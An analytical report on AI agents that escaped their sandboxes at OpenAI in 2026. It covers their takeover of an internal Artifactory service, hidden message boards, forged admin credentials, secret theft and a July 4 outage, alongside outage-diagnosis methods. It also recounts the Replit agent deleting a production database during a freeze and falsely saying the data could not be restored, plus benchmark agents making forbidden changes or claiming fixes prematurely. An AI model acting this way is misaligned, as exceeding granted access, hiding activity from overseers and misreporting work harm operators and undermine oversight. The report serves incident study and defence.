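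Mori and Johnson ran a simpler experiment, in which agents compete for a single resource with a fixed capacity. In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit. An agent scores a point if it requests a unit and total demand stays within capacity, or if it stays out and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents know the capacity and the number of players and can see how many requested the resource in recent rounds, but they cannot communicate. Mori and Johnson did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. Most agents also received a one-line personality, such as optimistic or cautious.

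With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each flipped a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%. The scoring rule doesn't explain the gap, because a coin flip is the random strategy that earns the group the most points in this setting.

The comparison between large and small models is weak evidence that more capable agents cause more overload. The runs also differed in personality and in how the researchers added randomness, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, and they report no confidence intervals. The models are also old; the large ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Personality had a bigger effect than size. When three agents competed for one unit, cautious groups overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic groups in 89%.

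Similar reasoning can cause an overload by raising every agent's demand or by lining up the timing of their requests. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to correlated decisions caused by the models' similar reasoning, but their figures only partly support this. In the groups with a single personality, the agents scored at least 2.88 out of 3 on a measure of how independently they acted. Optimistic agents overloaded the resource mainly because each requested it in about nine rounds out of ten. Staggering requests would help with the timing but do little about agents that all ask too often.

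Replacing similar agents with a mixture of different models does not always reduce overload. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents running very small language models competed for between one and six units of a resource, without knowing its capacity or how many agents there were. When the resource was scarce, using more diverse models and letting the agents learn from experience each increased overload. When it was plentiful, both reduced overload to nearly zero.

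The same reversal follows from simple probability. Suppose each of seven agents makes a request half the time. If they act independently, their requests exceed a capacity of one in about 94% of rounds and a capacity of six in under 1%. If they always act together, they exceed either capacity in half of rounds. Independence keeps demand close to its average, which helps only when the average is below capacity. Varied behaviour should therefore protect a shared repository with spare capacity. If average demand exceeds capacity, varying the agents' behaviour isn't enough, and the operator has to reduce demand or add capacity.

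### Legitimate agents on a public platform

The agents at OpenAI were misusing a repository, but ordinary coding agents can also strain a service. GitHub wrote in its post that it began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold in October 2025. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, and it gave the rapid growth of software development by agents since late December as the main reason. Its graphs show monthly peaks of 90 million merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted), 1.4 billion commits (saved changes) and 20 million new repositories.

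GitHub doesn't separate agents' activity from people's in these figures, and thirtyfold is a design target, not measured growth. But the post shows how one kind of activity can strain many parts of a platform. A single pull request may involve file storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. More pull requests add load to all of these, and the one with the least spare capacity becomes the bottleneck. GitHub reports that bottlenecks appeared faster than it expected. Its short-term fixes included moving some work out of its main database and redesigning how it checks users' logins.

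The post is good evidence that legitimate agents now drive capacity planning at a very large platform, but it doesn't document an outage that they caused. Two incidents prompted it. On April 23, a software fault unrelated to load produced incorrect merges in 2,092 pull requests. On April 27, the search system became overloaded and stopped returning results, and GitHub's preliminary explanation was an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

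GitHub also had some warning because its traffic grew over months, during which it could add servers and remove bottlenecks. An internal repository may go from little traffic to tens of thousands of agents in a single launch. Quotas and fair queueing can limit how much of a service each user takes, but only if the service can tell users apart, which it can't do when they share a credential.

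## What administrator rights add to ordinary load

An agent with an ordinary login can overload a service by sending it too many requests. Administrator rights also let an agent reduce the service's capacity, or break the service while sending very little traffic.

By the queueing formula, a server that can finish 1,000 requests a second and receives 800 takes 5 milliseconds per request on average. If an administrator installs a script that uses 15% of the server's processing time, the server can finish only 850 requests a second, and the average time rises to 20 milliseconds. If the script uses 20%, the server can finish only 800, and the average time grows without limit. Users are sending as many requests as before, so a graph of incoming traffic would not show the operator the problem.

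### Four ways to disrupt a service

Many services limit how many requests an account can send, how large an upload can be or how much storage a repository can use. Administrators can usually raise or remove these limits, and they can get around a per-account limit by creating more accounts. If one account can send 50 requests a second, 22 accounts can together send 1,100. There seems to be no documented case of an agent overloading a service this way. OpenAI reports that agents created administrator accounts in Artifactory, but it doesn't report that they removed or evaded a limit on load, or say whether Artifactory had any such limits.

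Administrators can also run extra code inside a service. At OpenAI, agents installed plugins in Artifactory that ran commands with the service's own rights. Such code competes with the service's normal work for processors, memory and disk. A single short request can start a job that runs for hours, so a cap on the number of requests would not prevent such a job. OpenAI doesn't say how much processing time the agents' commands used, so its account doesn't show that they slowed anything down.

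A change to settings or stored content can disrupt users who never notice the change. On July 19, an agent with full control of a test container in ExploitGym replaced the programs that accepted connections to it. Other agents were connecting to the same endpoints, which agents now controlled. OpenAI doesn't report whether any of the connecting agents' runs failed as a result.

Ten days earlier, on July 9, agents without administrator rights had begun exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to store their own container image (a packaged copy of the software that a container runs) under the name of a trusted one. A job that requested the trusted image could then have received the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. An administrator could have made the same substitution without exploiting a flaw.

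Deleting or recreating resources is the quickest way to cause an outage because it requires almost no traffic. The known deletions by OpenAI's agents were fairly minor. Agents using a message board accidentally deleted one another's work, according to extracts from WIRED's report on OpenAI's Black Hat talk, collected in skybrian's *OpenAI didn’t notice its AI agents using a message board*. They probably didn't need administrator rights for that. At Hugging Face, where agents had much more destructive power, one decided against deleting or rebooting infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). It kept using the access it had obtained.

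Recreating a resource can do damage even when the new copy is identical, because restarting a service may empty its cache and send all the traffic to the database. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied agents that repair systems. Venkata describes a hypothetical agent that restarts an unhealthy service and then takes further steps based on that first mistake. The Financial Times reported a possible real case at Amazon, where the coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an environment. An outage followed, but Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame.

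### A deletion with granted rights

The best-known deletion by an agent happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where users build software by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application there and posting about his progress on X. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin and Replit both described the incident publicly within days.

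Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data, meaning data in live use, while doing development work. Masad called this unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

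The agent had also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned the data or begun to rebuild it by hand, which would have prolonged the disruption.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The command and the instruction not to make changes are much firmer evidence.

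The agent at Replit received its rights as part of the product, and without write access to the production database, its command would have failed. Volume played no part in the loss. It was also easy to establish which action caused the loss, because there was one user, one agent and a written record of the session. None of this is true of the July 4 outage at OpenAI.

### Did administrator access cause the July 4 outage?

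For administrator access to have caused the outage, four things must be true:

1. Agents had administrator access to Artifactory before it failed.
2. They used that access.
3. Their use of it added to the load on the service or reduced its capacity.
4. Without that change, the service would have stayed up on July 4.

OpenAI's table of events is good evidence that agents had the access from June 26 and used it.

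It is much less clear whether this affected load or capacity. The commands must have used some processing time, though perhaps very little. The responders found "related configuration changes". One of these could have made the service slower or less stable, but OpenAI doesn't say what they did.

Administrator access may also have added load indirectly, by giving agents more to discuss on the message board. Between June 26 and July 4, agents used the board to share commands and their results, as well as credentials. If administrator access led to more discussion, the extra ordinary requests to read and write messages would have added load even if the plugins used almost no resources.

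The last condition, that the service would otherwise have stayed up, is the hardest to establish. Agents could generate heavy traffic with the shared credential they had used to build the board, so they didn't need administrator rights to overload the repository. But it might still have stayed up that day if they hadn't had those rights. If it was already close to its limit, a small amount of extra work from plugins could have brought it down.

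Agents held administrator access for eight days before the service failed, so the takeover itself is unlikely to have broken anything immediately. The delay would fit a slower effect, such as a disk filling up, or a damaging change made by an agent on July 4. The board had been running for 53 days by then. If the outage had been equally likely on each of those days, the chance of it falling in the last eight would have been about 15%. That is a weak reason to look at what changed in late June. Traffic was also probably growing throughout, which would make a late failure more likely. OpenAI had begun training its highly persistent model on June 11, and agents running on that model were using Artifactory by the time of the compromise.

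It also helps to compare the periods before and after OpenAI rebuilt the service:

| Period in 2026 | Approximate length | Message board in use | Known administrator access | Reported outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 to June 26 | 45 days | Yes | No | No |
| June 26 to July 4 | 8 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 8 to July 13 | 5 days | Yes | No | No |
| July 13 to July 19 | 6 days | Yes | Yes, at the start and end | No |

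The only reported outage came while agents had both the board and administrator access. But they had both again from July 13, apparently without an outage, so the combination doesn't always bring the service down. A very active board didn't bring down the rebuilt server either. The comparison can't show much more, because traffic figures are missing for the old server and because, when it rebuilt the service, OpenAI restricted the requests agents could make. The old server may also have had less capacity.

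OpenAI blames the volume of agent activity "within Artifactory", which could include commands that agents ran through plugins as well as messages on the board. The public evidence best supports heavy activity as the cause. Administrator access plausibly contributed, but nobody has shown that it was necessary.

Administrator access had a clearer effect on how long the service stayed down. After a simple overload, staff could have stopped the agents, cleared the backlog and restarted the old server. But once responders found accounts and plugins that agents had added, they could no longer trust that server and had to replace it. The rebuilt service came up nearly five and a half hours after the time OpenAI's table gives for the security incident. The compromise probably accounted for much of that time, whatever caused the original failure.

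### Conflicting accounts of the Black Hat talk

OpenAI presented the incident at Black Hat on August 5, three weeks before it published its technical report. In the meantime, most people relied on the video of the talk or on journalists' reports, which disagreed on several points.

According to one account, changed settings caused the outage. *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, says OpenAI discovered the message board only when "configuration changes caused a July 4 outage". The post attributes this to "the conference news" without naming a report.

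Journalists who covered the talk described the cause differently. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that agents gained control of the service and "their activity caused an outage". Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) says more specifically that the agents overloaded Artifactory.

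Two timelines based on the talk also describe an overload, but differ on what caused it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) attributes it to the agent activity that resulted from the June 26 compromise. Chaos Labs' *The swarm that wasn't supposed to exist* (2026) attributes it to "admin agent activity", which suggests that agents were using their administrator rights when they overloaded the service. Willison's wording also covers ordinary requests that followed from the compromise. Neither timeline quotes the speakers on this point, so the difference may come from how each summarised the same sentence.

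tbreak's *OpenAI’s AI agents ran a secret message board for months*, a second-hand article that cites WIRED, gives another version, in which the board crashed the service by becoming "big enough to break things". That is possible, since reading a large board can produce a lot of traffic. But the article's table attributes the outage more generally to agent activity, and OpenAI has never identified the board specifically as the cause.

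The evidence favours overload over configuration changes as the cause of the outage. The journalists' reports, both timelines and OpenAI's later written account all attribute it to the agents' activity, while the claim that configuration changes caused it has no traceable source. That claim may have arisen because responders found altered settings after the outage and someone mistook them for the cause. The changes could still have contributed, because a bad setting can cause an overload by reducing capacity. If OpenAI published the list of changes, engineers could check whether any of them had that effect.

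The early accounts also disagree about when the agents took over Artifactory, which affects how likely administrator access seems as the cause of the outage. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) dates the earlier incident to July 4–6 and doesn't mention an outage. A reader could infer that the service failed within hours of the takeover, which would make administrator access seem the obvious cause. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) dates the agents' theft of administrator credentials to May 26. If that date is right, the agents held the credentials for 39 days without bringing the service down, and administrator access would seem a much less likely cause.

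noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) compared SC Media's dates with a report in The Register that put the takeover on June 26. It concluded on August 7 that outsiders could verify neither. OpenAI's technical report has since confirmed the June 26 date. SC Media's dates match the outage and the response to it. The event that OpenAI records for May 26 is the first time that agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, which didn't require administrator rights.

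### The second compromise

Agents regained administrator access on July 13 through a different flaw. This time they obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens, so they could make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. Removing an administrator account would not have stopped them. That morning they used the access to list the service's users, groups, permissions and licences.

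On July 19, agents running on another internal model found the key and the code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. The new agents used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in, much as agents had previously benefited from notes on the message board.

The agents then took full control of a machine that hosted Artifactory and gained administrator rights over the research cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI managed as one system. OpenAI's security monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, although OpenAI doesn't report that agents interfered with it.

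Agents also created internet-facing load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among servers. OpenAI says these could have exposed a limited part of its internal container infrastructure to outside traffic, but it doesn't report any such traffic. Engineers size an internal service for a known set of jobs, so exposing one to the internet can bring unplanned demand as well as attackers.

The agents had much more power on July 19 than before the July 4 outage, yet OpenAI reports no loss of service. Staff learned of the problem from an unusual pattern of requests to systems that manage identities and permissions. Availability alarms alone would not have warned an operator of a takeover like this one.

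OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its investigation, but it doesn't say which findings. Redwood Research (2026), which published the review by Wijk and colleagues, says the review did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Repair and paused research

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods (groups of one or more containers that a cluster runs together) that models had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The full repair took more work than these steps, which a few people could complete in a night.

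Because agents had held administrator rights over the cluster, OpenAI couldn't assume it had found every change they had made. It reinstalled the software on machines it knew agents had compromised, and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. An ordinary overload takes much less work to repair, since the operator knows the traffic didn't change the system.

Research also stopped or slowed. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied outbound network access to all workloads in the container environment. By July 23 it had reported shutting down every workload that used the internal model's family, though it found and shut down one more version on July 29. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. At Black Hat, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said that the company was "consciously slowing down research"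 and that many teams were "dropping everything" to improve security. SC Media reported that the investigation involved more than 7 billion log entries, which OpenAI examined with the help of AI.

Like the outage, these losses were side effects. The agents were trying to get good scores on an evaluation, and a response that ended the evaluation did not help them. But people chose the response, and the agents did not determine its scale. Some of the security work was probably overdue, so OpenAI might have had to do it even if its agents had never left their sandboxes. Counting all of that work as harm from the incident would exaggerate the agents' share, but leaving it out would miss what may have been the largest setback to research. OpenAI has not published the staff hours, computing time or delays involved.

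The response also affected package installation, which OpenAI had provided Artifactory to handle. The July 4 outage interrupted that service for about a day. After the second compromise, OpenAI blocked its research containers from using Artifactory and then removed it from their environment.

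## How engineers diagnose an overloaded service

Site reliability engineers, who keep large computer services running, diagnose failures in a fairly standard way. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes a loop in which engineers observe the system, guess at possible causes, test the guesses and repeat. For an overloaded service, they confirm the symptom, find the resource that ran out, work out what made up the demand, look for recent changes, form competing explanations and test them. Only the tests give direct evidence of the cause, and engineers can't always run them.

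### The symptom and the saturated resource

An engineer who receives an alert first checks that the service is failing, because the fault may lie in the monitoring system or the network. The simplest check is to use the service as an ordinary user would, for example by installing a package. This can show that the service is failing now and for whom, but it does not show why.

To learn more, engineers measure latency, traffic, errors and saturation, which Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls the four golden signals. Each can mislead:

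| Signal | Meaning for a package repository | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time taken to answer a request | Quick error messages lower the average while users get nothing |
| Traffic | Requests or data per second | A few requests for very large listings barely raise the request count |
| Errors | Share of requests that fail | A reply marked as successful may contain the wrong content |
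| Saturation | How full the most limited resource is | An average over a minute hides short spikes |

Average response times often mislead engineers because they can hide a small share of very slow requests. In one of Google's examples, a service receives 1,000 requests a second and answers them in 100 milliseconds on average, but 1% of them, or ten a second, take five seconds, which is fifty times the average.

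The saturated resource suggests how the service failed. If the disk is full and the processors are idle, the engineer can look for whatever has been writing files and ignore most downloads. But the resource may have run out because of a fault somewhere else. Google points out that a slow database is a symptom to the engineer who runs it and a cause to the engineer who runs the website that depends on it. Engineers therefore compare the database's speed as measured from the web server with its speed as measured by the database itself. If the two measurements differ, the problem may be in the network between them.

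### Who sent the load and what changed

Engineers next divide the demand by client and by type of request. Suppose a repository that normally receives 700 requests a second now receives 1,000. Automated builds send 600, agents 300 and everyone else 100. The builds are the largest client, but they normally send 590, while the agents normally send 60, so the agents account for 240 of the 300 extra requests. Engineers also need to know how much work each type of request takes, since one search of the whole repository may take more than hundreds of downloads.

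This breakdown shows where the extra load came from only if the service can tell its clients apart, which it can't do when they share a credential. It doesn't show whether the extra load came before or after the fault. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives an example in a conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?* Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. When they lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work, and on Palcuie's graph the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude, Anthropic's model, repeatedly misread this pattern as a rise in demand and recommended more servers. The actual fault was the lost cache, and adding servers would not have explained why it was lost.

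Engineers also list recent changes, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. This can reveal the cause very quickly. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) came on.

In a large organisation, something has nearly always changed shortly before an outage. A company that makes 48 changes a day, spread evenly, will have made two in the hour before any outage, whether or not either contributed to it. Engineers therefore have good reason to suspect a recent change only if someone can explain how it would produce the symptom.

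### Rival explanations and tests

An explanation is easier to test if it predicts something that other explanations do not. Google describes an application on its cloud platform whose latency rose nearly tenfold and whose processor time nearly quadrupled. A spike in traffic was an unlikely cause, because it was brief and the slowdown lasted for days. A faulty update was also unlikely, because the trouble began on a Saturday, when nobody was changing the application or the platform. A general fault in the platform should have slowed other applications too, but none was affected. The engineers had ruled out these obvious causes without changing the system, but they had not yet found the actual one.

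A wrong early guess can also waste time. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, at first blamed an outage on November 18, 2025 on a huge denial-of-service attack (Cloudflare, 2025). The actual cause was an internal file that had grown too large for the company's software to accept. According to Computer Weekly, the team suspected an attack because the network seemed to recover briefly several times and because Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, went down too, by coincidence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the team took two and a half hours to identify the file and spent part of that time gathering details of the supposed attack.

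The most direct test is to remove the suspected load and see whether the service recovers. If it recovers after the operator stops the agents, their load contributed to the overload, but stopping another client, such as an automated build, might have worked just as well. For example, if a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,050, stopping any client that sends more than 50 will bring demand below capacity. If the service doesn't recover, the agents may still have caused the overload, because retries can keep a service down after the original load has gone.

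Engineers can get better evidence by replaying recorded traffic on a copy of the service, once with the agents' requests and once without. If the copy fails only with the agents' requests, they have good reason to think the service would have survived without those requests. But they need complete records of the requests and a copy in the same condition as the original, with the disk equally full and the cache holding the same data. Google warns that real systems may fail only from a particular state, or only when several factors combine, so engineers often have to settle for probable causes. Tests can also interfere with what they measure. For example, more detailed logging may make a slow service slower.

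OpenAI has not reported a replay test of the July 4 outage.

### Two overloads with ordinary causes

On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded OpenAI's systems, and ChatGPT, the company's programming interface and the video tool Sora failed or ran poorly for over four hours. OpenAI uses software called Kubernetes to manage the clusters of machines that run its services. Each cluster has a control plane, a set of servers that handles administration. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the monitoring service made every machine in a cluster send the control plane requests that took a lot of computing work, and each request took more work in a larger cluster.

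If the work needed to handle each machine's requests is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines would generate 2,500 times the load of a cluster of 100. This helps explain why OpenAI saw no problem when it tested the service on a smaller cluster. Before the rollout, its engineers had checked processor and memory use but not the load on the control plane, which ran out of capacity.

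Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, when customers began to notice the problem. Restoring every cluster took until 7:38, because engineers needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service that was overloading it. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking requests to the administrative interface and adding servers.

OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, a directory that depends on the control plane. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the directory, so services continued to work for up to 20 minutes after the control plane's problems began, while the rollout continued. An engineer who looked only at changes made in the minute before customers noticed could have missed the cause.

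The traffic alone would have looked a lot like misuse, because thousands of machines suddenly started making resource-intensive administrative requests. But OpenAI had a record of who had changed what and when. Engineers can't count on having such a record when agents take over a service, because the agents don't file change requests.

In a second, simpler case, some people couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in on the web for about 40 minutes on July 14, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that a routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Breaking traffic down by server would have shown the problem at once, but breaking it down by client might not have, because total demand need not have risen. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18 p.m. Pacific time, and service was back to normal by about 5:19. The evidence for the cause is strong because it is clear how the change would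 produce the overload, and reversing it ended the failure within about a minute.

### Recovery, evidence and two kinds of team

Google tells engineers facing a major outage to get the service working as well as possible before they look for the root cause. They can do this by diverting traffic, refusing some requests or switching off less important functions. This is sensible advice, but many repairs destroy evidence. A restart erases what the server held in memory, including its open connections and the commands it was running. Clearing a queue discards requests that could have shown who was sending them, and deleting files to free a full disk may remove the files that filled it.

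Preserving evidence can keep users waiting. Copying a large disk may take hours, and it adds to the load on an already overloaded server. Google recommends saving logs and similar evidence where possible, without delaying recovery. That is usually enough for an ordinary overload, but it may not be after a break-in, because an intruder with administrator rights could have altered the logs. On July 5, recovery work on Artifactory began before anyone treated the outage as a security incident, so some evidence may have been lost before OpenAI preserved the storage.

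Availability and security teams also have reasons to treat the same signal differently. Google advises against triggering an alert just because "something seems a bit weird", except when auditing the security of a very narrow part of a system. Engineers who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, so an availability team wants alerts only for problems that affect users or soon will. But a new administrator account doesn't slow the service for users, so an odd detail that an availability team would filter out may be a security team's only sign of an intruder.

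Even when both teams notice a problem, they may ask different questions about it. Palcuie describes a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to a bug in how the servers processed images, then found that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images each. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts created with the same email template, and nearly all the others had yet to send a request. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported the bug to the team that maintained the software without alerting the team that handles account abuse. That report would have been correct, but the fraud would have continued.

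### What an unauthorised account can show

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a clue should change an engineer's mind. Let $M$ be the explanation that agents were misusing the service and $E$ the new evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The left side is the odds of misuse after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is how many times more likely the evidence is if there was misuse than if there wasn't.

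Suppose one overload in ten comes from agent misuse and the rest from ordinary causes, and an engineer sees a surge in traffic. If a surge is equally likely under both explanations, it doesn't help the engineer tell them apart, and the probability of misuse stays at 10%.

The engineer then finds an administrator account that nobody authorised. If such an account is 90 times more likely to be found when an overload involves misuse than when it doesn't, the odds of misuse become 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, and the probability rises to about 91%. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 overloads, 200 involve misuse. Engineers find an unauthorised account in 90 of those 200 (45%) and in 9 of the other 1,800 (0.5%), so 90 of the 99 overloads with such an account involve misuse.

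So far, the example has treated "agents were misusing the service" and "misuse caused the overload" as the same thing. They can come apart, because agents may be misusing a service when something else overloads it. Suppose that misuse caused the overload in only 100 of the 200 cases and merely happened at the same time in the other 100. An unauthorised account is equally likely in both groups, since it results from the break-in and not from the overload. The 99 cases then divide as follows:

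| What happened | Overloads with an unauthorised account | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse caused the overload | 45 | 45% |
| Misuse was present, but something else caused the overload | 45 | 45% |
| No misuse | 9 | 9% |

The probability of misuse is still 91%, but the probability that it caused the overload is only 45%. Finding more traces of the break-in, such as plugins or altered accounts, wouldn't help much to establish whether the misuse caused the overload, because such traces are about as likely either way.

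A removal test, in which engineers stop the agents and check whether service recovers, would help identify the cause. If stopping the agents restores service in 80% of the cases in the first row and 20% of the cases in the other two, about 36 cases remain in the first row and 11 in the others after a recovery. The probability that misuse caused the overload then rises to about 77%. All these figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for agent misuse. But the responders on July 5 were in a similar position, because the account and plugins they found were strong evidence of a compromise and much weaker evidence of why the service had failed.

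### A coincidence on July 19

Events that coincide in time are especially easy to mistake for cause and effect. On July 19, 2026, the day that agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's research cluster, some ChatGPT users couldn't load or continue conversations between about 7:08 and 8:05 a.m. Pacific time (14:08 to 15:05 UTC). The problem occurred after that day's security alert about the agents and before OpenAI began trying to stop their runs.

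OpenAI (2026) attributes the ChatGPT outage to maintenance on its cloud infrastructure. During that work, one copy of a database became unavailable in one region, and the remaining copies there could not handle all the requests. Slow and failed requests made caches less effective, which put more load on other services. The automatic safeguards didn't move enough traffic elsewhere, so engineers began redirecting it by hand at about 7:46, and service recovered by 8:05. This explains where the failure began, how it spread and why redirecting traffic ended it, without any involvement by the agents. OpenAI's technical report on the agents' activity also rules out any effect on its products.

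The overlap between agent activity and an outage looks striking mainly because both events are memorable. If a large service has a partial outage on one day in five, any unrelated event has a 20% chance of falling on an outage day. Someone who compares agent activity with outages over several weeks should expect a few matches even if there is no connection.

### How well AI systems find root causes

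Researchers have built several benchmarks to test whether AI agents can do this work. One of them, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), uses incidents from ITBench, a collection that IBM released in 2025. It gives a model the records of 59 incidents on Kubernetes clusters, including alerts, logs and a map of how the services connect. For each incident, the model searches the records with ordinary commands and names the components it considers responsible. It scores zero if it misses any cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes, so a model that names the only cause and one other component scores 50%.

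When Artificial Analysis launched its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average score, 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. Longer investigations did not produce better answers in the launch results. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

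In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also examined how models reached their answers. They created 754 failures of 57 types in two test applications and recorded the system's state each time, so that every model could investigate the same incidents. A model had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The eleven models averaged 59% accuracy on one application and 49% on the other, and the best scores were 78% and 68%.

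For each failure, the researchers also identified the evidence an investigator would need to justify the diagnosis. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all of it in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second. In a benchmark, this still counts as a success because the researchers planted the fault and know the answer. After a real outage, engineers have no known answer to check a diagnosis against, so they have to judge it by the evidence.

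In both benchmarks, the task is to identify the component that failed, not who sent the load or why. For the July 4 outage, such an answer might be little more than "Artifactory", which the responders knew from the start.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested repair by giving agents an hour to fix each of 20 faults in realistic applications handling simulated traffic. An agent passed if the service performed normally under continuing load, the fix lasted, and the agent made only permitted changes. The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

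The agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. Even when they made every change in the reference solution, they failed 41% of the time. About half of those failures occurred because the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a separate benchmark of database faults, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

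In 448 of the failed attempts in *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change, most often in a different part of the system from the fault. Giving an agent administrator rights to repair an outage can therefore cause another outage.

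## Why agent load is hard to separate from normal load

To trace an overload to agents, engineers need to know who sent each request and why. A package repository's request log may show neither. At OpenAI, many agents shared one login to a service the company had provided for them, and they used it for permitted and unpermitted work at the same time. Other records could have helped separate the two kinds of work, but some were incomplete and agents had tampered with others.

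### Many agents behind one login

Suppose 1,000 agents each send 10 requests a minute through a shared login. The log records this as one user sending 10,000 requests a minute. If one agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 1,000, the total rises to 10,990. If every agent becomes slightly busier and sends 11, it rises to 11,000. The two totals differ by only 10 requests, but an operator would want to stop a looping agent and might add capacity for a busier group.

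Logs usually include the network address that each request came from, which can help identify the agent. But a container lasts only as long as its run, so one agent's address may belong to another later the same day. If all the containers connect through a common gateway, the log may show only the gateway's address. Engineers then need a second record of which run was using which address at what time. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had one. It had considered the problem, since it lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its network controls were designed to reduce, but the shared credential made the problem harder to solve.

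Withdrawing a shared login doesn't necessarily let the operator identify who sent each request. OpenAI withdrew the login from new research workloads when it rebuilt Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent's reasoning from July 8, in which it noted that it could browse the repository without logging in. Such requests carry no user name, so some traffic that used to be logged under the shared name may have ended up logged without one.

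The agents had a similar problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages with a code that only the holder of a secret key could produce. At least 19 agents posted keys that day, but they signed only 429 of the more than 60,000 messages on the board. The investigators eventually matched almost any message they tried to its author, but they needed the agents' transcripts (records of each run's reasoning and actions) to do it.

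### Permitted and unpermitted requests

A separate login for each agent would not reveal the purpose of its requests. OpenAI set up Artifactory for agents, so an agent that downloaded a package was using it as intended. But the same agent could also post to the message board between downloads, from the same container and with the same rights.

Whether OpenAI permitted a request could also depend on the agent's task. Two agents might download the same old version of an image library, one because its programming task needs that version. The other has an ExploitGym task, which requires it to attack the current version through one specified flaw, and it hopes to find an easier way in. The repository receives identical requests and has no record of the instructions that distinguish them. Wijk and colleagues report that agents on these tasks often thought of downloading other versions of the software,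 and that this drew them towards misusing Artifactory.

Agents' messages could also look like ordinary use. On the first board after the rebuild, agents wrote each message as the invented name of a discussion page and asked Artifactory to fetch that page. In a count of requests, these requests would probably look like any other attempt to fetch a page.

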